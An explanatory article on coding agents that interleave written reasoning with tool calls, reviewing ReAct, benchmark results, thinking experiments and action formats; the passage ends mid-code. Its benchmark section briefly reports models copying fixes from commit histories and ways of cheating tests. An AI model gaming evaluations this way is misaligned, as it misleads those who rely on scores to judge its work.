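# Interleaving reasoning and action in coding agents, and its effect on multi-step task success

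## How a coding agent alternates reasoning and action

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Given a bug report and a program's source code, it might search the files, run the program, edit a function and run the tests, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Between tool calls, the model can also write out its reasoning, such as what a test failure probably means, which file to open next, or whether its first idea about the bug still holds. Researchers call this interleaving reasoning and action. Generating the reasoning takes time and money, and it is not obvious in advance that an agent that reasons between actions will finish more tasks than one that only acts.

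### The parts of the loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. A separate program, the harness, builds the model's input, runs the functions the model requests and returns the results. *Changes to How coding agents work* (Willison, 2026) illustrates this with a weather lookup. Instructions at the start of the input, which the user does not normally see, describe a weather function and how to request it. When the user asks about San Francisco, the model ends its output with a short tagged line that names the function and the city. The harness detects the tag, runs the function and calls the model again with the tagged line and the temperature added to the input, so the model can answer. A tool is any function that the harness will run in this way. In its own tests of coding agents, the research group Epoch AI supplies one tool for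 shell commands, one for viewing and editing files, and one for applying patches, which are lists of line changes (*SWE-bench Verified*).

A thought is the reasoning the model writes before a tool call. An action is the tool call itself, or a shell command or piece of code in its place. An observation is what the environment returns, such as file contents, test results or an error message. One round of thought, action and observation is a step, and the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) write a trajectory as a list of triples, $[(t_1,a_1,r_1),\ldots,(t_n,a_n,r_n)]$, where $r$ is the result of the action. Their sample of 120 trajectories from three agents contained 2,822 steps, or about 24 per trajectory.

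In outline, the harness runs this loop:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
for step in range(max_steps):
    thought, action = model(context)
    context.append(thought)          # may be empty
    context.append(action)
    if action == "submit":
        break
    observation = run(action)        # the only contact with the repository
    context.append(observation)
return repository
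```

The context is the text that the model receives at a given step. In this simple version, it only grows. The limit on steps varies between agents. Of those that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, RepairAgent stops at 40 steps and OpenHands at 100. Epoch AI instead sets a budget in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. It reminds the model after every turn how many tokens remain, and makes it submit whatever it has once it exceeds the budget.

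The cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps, because the harness resends the whole history at each call. If every step adds $k$ tokens, then $n$ calls read about $k(1+2+\cdots+n) \approx kn^2/2$ tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a fifty-step run ends with a context of about 50,000 tokens but has read about 1.3 million. Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper but does not remove them, so a thought that stays in the context adds to the cost of every later step.

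### Chain of thought, then ReAct

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022, preceded the loop of reasoning and action. It has a model write out several reasoning steps before answering, for instance, an arithmetic or common-sense question, but the model receives no outside information as it reasons. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued in *ReAct* that such reasoning relies entirely on what the model has already learned, so one invented fact early on can make the later steps wrong. Other groups were then using models to choose actions in games and on web pages, mostly without written reasoning about goals or progress. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, combined written reasoning with such actions.

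The formal change is small. At time $t$ an agent has the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

that is, every observation and action so far, where for a coding agent $o_1$ includes the task. It chooses the next action $a_t$ from a set $A$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each action given the context. Yao and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}$ for everything that can be put into words, and let the agent choose from the combined set $\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$. The agent may now "act" by writing a piece of free text, and that piece of text is a thought. The two kinds of choice update the context differently:

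- after a thought $\hat{a}_t \in \mathcal{L}$, the context becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and the environment neither changes nor replies;
- after an action $a_t \in A$, the environment carries it out and replies, and the context becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.

(Here a thought takes up a tick of the clock by itself, whereas a step as defined above bundles it with the action that follows. Some actions, such as reading a file, also leave the environment as it was, but they still return an observation.)

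A thought therefore adds no new information about the repository, but it can change the next action, because the model picks that action from a context that now includes a conclusion. Without the thought, the model would have to get from a long history to the right command in one step, and Yao and colleagues argue that this mapping is often too indirect for that. In their example, from a text game set in a house, an agent without thoughts fails to register that a sink holds no pepper shaker, although the history shows this, and keeps issuing actions that cannot work.

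ReAct does not require a thought before every action. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model strictly alternate thoughts and actions. For tasks with many actions, they let the model decide when to write a thought, so thoughts appeared only occasionally. They produced this behaviour mainly by prompting PaLM-540B, a Google model, with one to six handwritten example trajectories that included thoughts. They reported gains over prompting with actions alone, but none of these tasks involved programming.

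### A bug fix in five steps

The following example trajectory is invented and far shorter than most real ones. The agent receives this task: "`page_count(20, 10)` returns 3. Twenty items at ten per page should give 2."

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the function first. | `grep -rn -A 2 "def page_count" shop/` | `shop/paging.py`, line 14; the body is `return total // size + 1` |
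| 2 | This adds a page even when the items fill the last page exactly. I'll confirm it, and check that 21 items behave. | Run `page_count` on (20, 10) and (21, 10) | `3 3` |
| 3 | The first value is wrong and the second is right. Rounding up would fix one and keep the other. | Change the body to `return (total + size - 1) // size` | File saved |
| 4 | Other code may depend on the old behaviour, so I'll run the existing tests. | `pytest tests/test_paging.py` | 6 passed, 1 failed: `page_count(0, 10)` should be 1, got 0 |
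| 5 | An empty list still needs one page. The old formula gave that by accident. I'll keep the rounding and set a minimum of 1. | Change the body to `return max(1, (total + size - 1) // size)` and rerun the tests | 7 passed |

The agent then submits. Its fifth thought depends on a test failure that did not exist until the agent made its first edit, so the agent could not have responded to it by reasoning before step 1. A very careful reader of the code might have foreseen the empty list, but in a real repository with thousands of files there is much more that nobody foresees. However, the observation in step 4 is explicit enough that a good model might well make the same final edit without writing anything first.

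### Prompted thoughts and native thinking

In ReAct, the model writes thoughts because its prompt contains examples of them. Other harnesses include instructions to reason. In both cases, the thought is part of the model's ordinary output, and the harness distinguishes it from the action by its format. Native thinking is reasoning that a model is trained to produce without such examples or instructions, and model providers usually return it in a separate field. Willison dates its arrival across the leading model families to 2025 and notes that many coding agents now let the user adjust the amount.

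The difference matters to anyone studying what reasoning contributes. A builder can remove prompted thoughts by editing the prompt, but the same edit does little to a model with native thinking, which may keep reasoning in its separate field. An experimenter who looks only at the visible output could easily mistake that model for one that acts without thinking.

When a model reasons is separate from how the builder obtains that reasoning. A model may think once, after reading the task, and then issue tool calls with nothing in between. With interleaved thinking, it also reasons after observations arrive. In the invented example, a model that thinks once could plan steps 1 to 4 in advance, but would have to go from the failed test to the corrected line without writing out any new reasoning. Willison's view, a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, is that mixing reasoning with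 tool calls is especially useful for debugging because the model can follow function calls back towards the source of a fault.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

Measurements mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, usually a bug report, that the project's developers later resolved. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a code change, which is then tested with tests the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of these tests. Some fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that the agent's change doesn't break something else. In the example above, a test that 20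 items make 2 pages would belong to the first group and the test of the empty list to the second. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. On February 23, 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. One reason was flawed tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix under any other name fails. The other reason was that models had seen some tasks in training. Every leading model that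 OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. The first hints came from GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a task in the web framework Django, where it mentioned a parameter that the issue did not specify and recalled roughly which later release had introduced it.

Scores have still kept rising. R&D World (2026) lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for its Mythos 5, as of June. OpenAI's percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks. A model that resolves 95% of 500 tasks fails only 25, so it must pass at least 57 of those 82, which OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Good guesses about what a project's developers would have done may explain some of these passes, but it is hard to believe they explain all of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

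SWE-bench Pro has the same design with longer tasks, drawn from both public and private repositories. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the best models resolved about 23% of the public tasks at launch, when most top models were scoring above 70% on Verified. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others raise them by accepting incomplete fixes. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'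 commit histories, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work, from software and system administration to science and security. The agent works at a command line in a container (an isolated computing environment) prepared for each task. Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with a human-written solution and a set of tests. The tests check the final state of the container or the files the agent produced, not the steps it took. Leading agents scored under 65% on that version. By mid-2026 several had passed 80% on a corrected edition, and the maintainers replaced the task set. When version 3.0 was released, the Terminal-Bench team reported that the best models scored about 34%. That version also moves the agent's files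 to a separate container for grading, which prevents many ways of cheating the tests.

Version 4.0 followed in August 2026. It has 66 tasks, all with the same eight-hour limit. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. In late November the top scores were 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The order of those three means little, because one task is worth 1.5 points and the October leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives margins of around plus or minus three points for variation between runs. Each entry on that leaderboard also combines a model, a harness and an effort setting, so a difference between two entries may not come from the models.

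These benchmarks grade only the final files, so an agent that reasons at length before every command gets the same credit as one that writes no reasoning if both produce the same files. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of each other, although Sol used about half as many tokens and took more actions.

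## Whether to have the agent write its reasoning before each action

A thought can raise an agent's resolve rate only by leading to better actions. It could do this by giving the model more computation before it chooses a command, by recording a conclusion that later steps can use, or by making the agent interpret an error before responding to it. These explanations could all be true, but each implies that thoughts should help in different situations, so a builder who knows which ones hold can use tokens where they help.

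### Three ways a thought could help

A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it has to issue a command immediately, it must infer everything it needs within that amount. Written reasoning removes the limit because each new token can build on results the model has already written. If this is why written reasoning helps, it should help most when an action depends on a long chain of inferences, such as following a value through five functions, and hardly at all when the action is obvious, such as listing a directory. It should also help more than a majority vote over several short, independent attempts that uses just as many tokens, because those attempts can't build on one another.

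Storing a conclusion in a written thought affects later actions as well as the next one. After an agent has opened twenty files and found nothing wrong in nineteen, the evidence is all in the context, but spread over thousands of lines. A thought such as "the parser is fine, so the fault must be in the cache" puts the conclusion in one place. If thoughts help mainly through this storage, they should help more in longer runs, and agents without them should reopen files and retest ideas they have already ruled out. Editing or deleting an earlier thought should also change later actions. Yao and colleagues give one example from a household text game, in which their ReAct agent was failing because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent succeeded. This is a single example, though, and the hints gave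 the agent information it did not have.

The last explanation is that writing out reasoning helps the agent recover from failures. A command may fail because the command is wrong, the code is wrong, or the environment lacks something. An agent that reacts at once may retry the command with a small variation, whereas one that first writes down what the error probably means may choose a different kind of response. If this explanation is right, the benefit should be concentrated in the steps that follow errors and surprises, and agents that write their reasoning should repeat failing commands less often. Reasoning only once at the start should give little of this benefit.

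### Compounding errors

A small improvement per step can greatly raise the success rate of a long run. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and at each one the agent has a 3% chance of making an error that ruins the run. The agent succeeds with probability $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. If writing a thought after each observation lets it notice and repair half of these errors, the fatal error rate drops to 1.5% per step, and the probability of success rises to $0.985^{30} \approx 0.64$. Repairs add steps, but a run needs only about $30 \times 0.015 = 0.45$ of them on average. Even at four or five steps per repair, the run grows by about two steps, which lowers the probability of success only to about 0.62.

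Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this in a general form. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the length of task that the agent completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For even odds of success ($s = 0.5$), that gives about 23 steps at 97% accuracy and 46 steps at 98.5%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss, but the agent can now complete tasks twice as long with the same odds of success.

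Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent and that each has a 3% chance of a fatal error. In real runs, some steps are riskier than others. Listing a directory rarely ruins anything, but settling on the wrong function as the source of a bug can waste all the work that follows. Error rates also vary between tasks. If half the tasks have a 1% error rate per step and half have 5%, the average is still 3%, but the agent completes about 48% of the 30-step tasks instead of 40%. Few errors are fatal immediately, because an agent can undo a bad edit when a test fails. One error can also make the next more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues set out to measure.

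### Long execution with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that only its length could make hard. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values and reported the running total. It needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan, because the words it received determined each step.

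With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models did lookup and addition almost perfectly over long runs when tested on each alone, but struggled to keep a running total while also looking things up.

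Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did. Larger models did well with a long history if it was correct, but even models with hundreds of billions of parameters got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The model tends to continue the pattern in its context, so a history of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. The 3% in the arithmetic above would therefore rise after the first mistake.

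Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. But Gemma3 models prompted to write a chain of thought still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The experimenters also removed the thinking from earlier turns, which may have helped by leaving less old reasoning in the context. Another of their tests gives some support to this second reason, which concerns the context rather than thinking itself. In that test, models without thinking also did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Prompting an agent to "think step by step" may therefore protect it less from its own earlier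 mistakes than trained thinking does.

Sinha and colleagues tested sequential computation by giving models many words in a single turn and finding the largest number of them that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large non-thinking models managed more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the thinking model built on it, handled more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. When the sums were replaced with products of 2×2 matrices, models without reasoning could not multiply even two. For Gemma3-12B, the researchers also tried spending the tokens in parallel, by taking a majority vote over enough short answers to match the length of a chain of thought. The vote helped slightly, but much less than the chain of thought did.

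This is good evidence that sequential reasoning lets a model do things it otherwise cannot, but weaker evidence about coding agents, because they can add up a thousand numbers with one line of Python. The agent still has to reason in words about questions it can't easily hand to a program, such as what the user meant or which of two designs fits the rest of the repository. The models are also from 2025, so the absolute figures are out of date.

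### ReAct against acting alone and reasoning alone

ReAct's own experiments are closer to an agent at work. Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of their example trajectories, so the examples were closely matched. They removed the thoughts to make an acting-only prompt, and the actions and observations to make a chain-of-thought prompt. The results below are for PaLM-540B, in percent.

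| Benchmark | Measure | Acting alone | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | exact match | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | accuracy | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | success, best of six prompts | 45 | not tested | 71 |
| WebShop | success | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 |

HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim. On both, the agent could search Wikipedia and look up strings on a page. ReAct, which interleaves thoughts with actions, scored about two points higher than acting alone on each. Reasoning alone, without access to Wikipedia, did worse than ReAct on FEVER but better on HotpotQA. Sampling 21 chains of thought and taking the majority answer raised the HotpotQA score further, to 33.4%, and about matched ReAct on FEVER, at 60.4%. The best scores, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on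 FEVER, came from combining ReAct with this sampling method and switching from one to the other when ReAct gave no answer or the samples had no clear majority. For questions that a model can largely answer from memory, interleaving had no clear advantage over sampling several chains of thought and taking the majority answer.

The gains were much larger on tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, the household text game, a task such as finding a lamp and examining a sheet of paper under it may take more than 50 steps. Even the worst of six ReAct prompts (48%) beat the best of six acting-only prompts (45%) over the 134 test games, so the advantage doesn't depend on comparing each method's best prompt. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop with 1.18 million products for one that meets a customer's requirements. The ten-point gain there, on 500 test instructions, is too large to attribute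 to chance. Yao and colleagues report that agents without thoughts failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the game, as the storage explanation predicts.

The logs provide less support for the idea that thoughts help agents recover from errors. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, so access to Wikipedia kept the reasoning tied to evidence. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought. Agents frequently repeated the same thought and action, so writing a thought after an unhelpful observation did not ensure a new response to it. Yao and colleagues suspect that the repetition was partly due to their decoding method, which always took the most likely next token.

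In another ALFWorld test, prompts whose examples contained frequent thoughts that only restated the goal and the current subgoal did worse than ReAct, whose thoughts were occasional and unrestricted. The best prompt of this kind succeeded in 53% of games, against 71% for ReAct. Because the test changed both the frequency and the content of the thoughts, we can't tell which mattered, but the result does not support requiring a thought before every command.

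None of these benchmarks involved fixing code in a repository, where written reasoning could help more or less than it did here. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after an impossible action, which doesn't explain what went wrong. A failing test is usually more explicit, as in the `page_count` example, so a model may need less written reasoning to use it. But a repository also has far more to keep track of than a kitchen in ALFWorld.

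### ReAct-style prompting on Bash and SQL

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) tested the method on tasks closer to programming. They built environments in which a model issues SQL queries or Bash commands and sees the result of each. The 1,034 SQL tasks were questions about databases, and the 200 Bash tasks included counting files and changing permissions. Using GPT-3.5-turbo, they compared ReAct with two other ways of using up to ten turns or so. "Try Again" shows the model the output and lets it issue another command. "Plan & Solve" has the model write a plan first and then carry it out. They also scored a single attempt with no feedback.

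| | Single attempt | Try Again | Plan & Solve | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, success | 10.5% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% |
| Bash, success | 34.5% | 46.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% |
| SQL, commands that could not run | not compared | 46.4% | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Bash, commands that could not run | not compared | 24.9% | 53.3% | 20.4% |

ReAct was the best method on SQL and the worst on Bash. The Bash result is partly due to a stopping rule that unfairly favored Try Again. A Try Again run ended as soon as the environment's scoring function gave full marks, so the model succeeded if any of its ten attempts was right. With ReAct and Plan & Solve, the model had to decide for itself when it had finished. This disadvantage makes ReAct's SQL result more impressive.

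Help from the scoring function does not fully explain why ReAct did worse on the Bash tasks. A single attempt had no such help, yet the model succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% when ReAct added thoughts and more turns. The Bash tasks are graded partly on the output of the last command, so an agent that runs one more command to check its work could spoil a correct answer. That may explain some of the loss, although Yang and colleagues do not report how much.

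The SQL gain also has a mundane explanation, which is that the model did not know the table and column names at the start. Under Try Again, it tended to invent them, and it began looking them up on the second turn. Yang and colleagues note that the reasoning prompts made it invent names less often. When they supplied the database's structure in the prompt, a single attempt with no thoughts succeeded 67.9% of the time and Try Again 72.8%, both above ReAct without that information. Much of the benefit of the thoughts may therefore have come from getting the agent to look up the names before it queried. A builder can get the same effect by instructing the agent to inspect the tables first or by putting their structure in the context.

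### The objection from worked examples

All of the ReAct prompts so far contained demonstrations or other guidance, which could explain the gains instead. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the model mostly imitates the examples, and that its success has little to do with the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. They tested this in AlfWorld, the same household game, by changing only the two worked examples in the prompt. The original ReAct prompts always used examples of the same type of task the agent had to solve. If the agent had to heat something, both examples showed an agent heating something.

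The table gives the share of games won, in percent, with GPT-3.5 playing 134 games and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus playing 60.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| *Placement and content of thoughts* | | | | |
| All thoughts together at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Same, without specific objects or places | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
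| A stock phrase in place of each thought | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Subtasks in reverse order within thoughts | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions, with no advice on what to do next | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, with an explanation of each | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| *Similarity to the task* | | | | |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
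| Different goal location, pointless repeated actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one for each type of task | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the two from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where every model given two examples of the wrong type failed almost every task, even though the task types share most of their actions. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task was to put two objects there. A person who had understood the first task would hardly notice the difference. The models clearly depended heavily on having a similar example to copy.

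The results on the placement of thoughts also count against interleaving. All three OpenAI models did much better when the examples put all the thoughts at the start, even though AlfWorld reveals a cupboard's contents only once the agent reaches it. If thoughts helped mainly by interpreting new observations, this change should have lowered scores. It did lower Claude 3 Opus's score, but by only four games out of 60.

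The evidence that the content of the thoughts does not matter is less convincing. When Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, the OpenAI models scored about the same or better. But Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the original condition, fell from 56.6% to 30% over 60 games. It fell just as far with the explanations of failed actions. Perhaps the content made no difference to weaker models because they often could not turn a thought into a valid action. Verma and colleagues found that the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

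Thoughts may still contribute to success even if success depends on similar examples. Yao and colleagues made their acting-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same trajectories, so both methods had equally similar examples, and similarity cannot explain a gap between them. Reasoning only at the start also depended on similar examples. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned this way, two examples of the wrong type cut its score from 46.6% to 10.4%. Examples of the right type seem to have been necessary whether the model reasoned at the start or between actions. The original comparison with acting alone is still the better test of whether thoughts add something, for the one large model that Yao and colleagues used.

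How far this warning applies to a coding agent depends on its prompt. If the prompt includes worked bug fixes, the warning applies in full, and the builder should test the agent on tasks that do not resemble them. Many coding agents receive only instructions, tool descriptions and the task, so the finding about example similarity cannot explain their results. A broader version of the objection still holds, because training may have supplied the examples instead. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that models can reproduce some fixes from memory, and an agent that remembers a fix may write a plausible thought that has no influence on the fix. The stock-phrase test is also still worth running, because it separates the effect of a thought's content from the effect of having any text there at all. However, Verma and colleagues allowed only 100 tokens per output, so their results provide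 little evidence about an agent that reasons for several paragraphs before it edits a file.

### Removing prompted reasoning from a coding agent

No published experiment seems to remove all the written reasoning from a coding agent built on a current model while leaving the rest unchanged, but some come close. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes a test on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without native thinking. The prompt gave no worked trajectories. It told the model that it "MUST plan extensively before each function call" and reflect on the results of earlier calls, rather than only making tool calls. These instructions raised the pass rate by 4%.

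OpenAI's reported 4% gain is the most direct answer available for a model without native thinking, but OpenAI does not say how many runs it made or whether 4% means percentage points. If it does, the gain is 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is useful but small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm it. The instruction may also have led the agent to test more or work for longer, so the written plan may not have been the only change. OpenAI credits a set of three instructions, including this one, with a gain of close to 20%. The other two told the agent to keep going until it had solved the problem and to read files instead of guessing. If the effects are roughly additive, those two accounted for considerably more of the gain than the request for reasoning.

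Other studies that sound relevant test something other than writing reasoning before each action. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switches off a plan that the agent keeps up to date, but leaves a reasoning step in every turn. *SHERLOC* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model trained to think, which recalled 74.0% of bug locations, with a sibling trained only to follow instructions, which recalled 10.2%. That comparison concerns native thinking, and the second model produced no valid output in 87% of cases, so the gap may reflect how well the models handle the tool protocol more than how well they find bugs. Outside software engineering, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the private scratchpad from an agent that solves abstract puzzles lowered its score from 57.50%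 to 51.75% and cut its cost by 32%. The experiment does not separate the benefit of writing more tokens from the benefit of keeping them in a scratchpad.

*Second Thought* (2026) provides some evidence about the value of recalling earlier conclusions. It runs parallel reasoning branches while the main agent acts and waits for results. One branch recalls constraints from earlier in the run, and another rehearses what to do next. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro, the full system resolved 52.0% of tasks, compared with 48.7% for the baseline. Removing the recall branch lowered the score to 48.0%, the largest drop from removing any one branch, while removing the rehearsal branch left it at 52.0%. This fits the idea that recalling earlier conclusions helps, but the recall branch alone scored 46.0%, below the baseline. These differences are only a few points, and small changes in the setup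 might reorder the results.

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of reasoning in coding agents' logs. Liu, Kim and colleagues searched 7,955 trajectories for code reasoning, meaning text written before the agent acts that reasons about how code will behave when it runs. About two-thirds of the trajectories contained some. Agents resolved 69.84% of the tasks in which they reasoned this way and 50.81% of the others.

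The 19-point gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because it pools 14 combinations of model and harness, and a stronger model may both reason more and succeed more. OpenAI's models do not reveal their native thinking, so some of their trajectories may have been counted as lacking code reasoning when it was hidden. However, agents reasoned somewhat more on difficult tasks, which should make reasoning look less useful than it is. When each harness was analyzed separately, the association between reasoning and success was very strong for mini-SWE-Agent but only just statistically significant for the other three that had enough data to test.

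Liu and colleagues then went beyond correlation by building DeskCheck, which makes an agent reason about code at set points. Before editing, the agent traces the program's likely execution paths. After writing a patch, it works through it by hand on a concrete input and compares the result with what the issue requires. It then checks each requirement separately, and works out inputs and expected outputs for unusual cases before writing tests. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck raised the resolve rate from 54.72% to 65.25% with MiniMax-M3, from 53.08% to 59.37% with GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 42.82% to 51.16% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

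With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck resolved 97 tasks that plain mini-SWE-Agent did not, while the plain agent resolved only about 20 that DeskCheck did not. When Liu and colleagues gave the plain agent two more tries at those 97 tasks, it solved 16, so run-to-run luck explains some of the difference but not most of it. DeskCheck also divides the work among sub-agents with separate contexts and builds a map of which functions call which, so the overall gain is not due to the reasoning alone. An ablation with MiniMax-M3 on a subset of the tasks gives better evidence of the reasoning's effect. As Liu and colleagues added the code-reasoning steps stage by stage, the resolve rate rose from 53% to 68%.

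In one of their cases, an agent had to add a function to Ansible, a tool for automating servers. The function had to raise an error when a parent process called it. The plain agent wrote a nearly correct function with a faulty condition. It spent 14 steps trying to set up a test in a separate process, failed, and submitted the patch untested. DeskCheck wrote the same first patch, then worked out in writing what would happen in a parent process, found that the error would not occur, and corrected the condition. The sequential-computation explanation applies here, because the agent used written reasoning to work out a result it could not observe. The case suggests that written reasoning is most valuable where running the code is difficult.

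All of the models in DeskCheck's evaluation ran at high reasoning effort, so the plain agents were already reasoning. The extra gain came from telling the models what to reason about and when. For a builder using such a model, the evidence better supports asking it to trace its patch on a concrete input before submitting than telling it to think before every command.

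## Choosing between tool calls, shell commands and Python code as actions

How often an agent needs to reason between actions depends partly on how much it can do in one action. An agent that can change only one file at a time needs a step for each file and may write a thought before each one, while an agent that can write a short program may change all the files in one step. The form of the action also affects what a run costs and which mistakes the agent can make.

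### One job in three forms

A structured tool call names a function that the harness offers and gives its arguments, often in JSON, a standard text format for labelled values. An editing tool, for instance, may take a file path, the old text and the new text. A shell command is a line like those programmers type at a terminal, and it can pass one program's output to another. A code action is Python code that the harness executes, and the observation is whatever the code prints or the error it raises. Many products offer more than one of these. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) counts more than 18 tools in both Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the open-source OpenCode, and both can also run shell commands.

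Suppose a developer has renamed the function `get_rate` in `shop/tax.py` to `tax_rate`. Twelve files still import and call it by its old name. A few others use an unrelated `get_rate` from `shop/currency.py`, which must keep its name.

With structured tools, the agent searches for the old import line, reads each of the twelve files, replaces the name in each, and runs the tests. That takes 1 + 12 + 12 + 1 = 26 steps. The reads are often required because some harnesses, including the one Fan and colleagues built, block edits to a file the agent has not opened. Their harness can also run up to eight reads at once, which would reduce the total to 16 steps. But agents do not seem to combine calls very often. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded about 4,300 of their own sessions with Claude Code and Codex, and found about 430,000 tool calls in 350,000 steps, or 1.2 per step.

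With a shell, the same job takes three steps, one for each of these commands:

```
grep -rl "from shop.tax import get_rate" shop/
grep -rl "from shop.tax import get_rate" shop/ | xargs sed -i 's/\bget_rate\b/tax_rate/g'
pytest -q
```

With Python, it can take one:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import re, subprocess

changed = []
for path in Path("shop").rglob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
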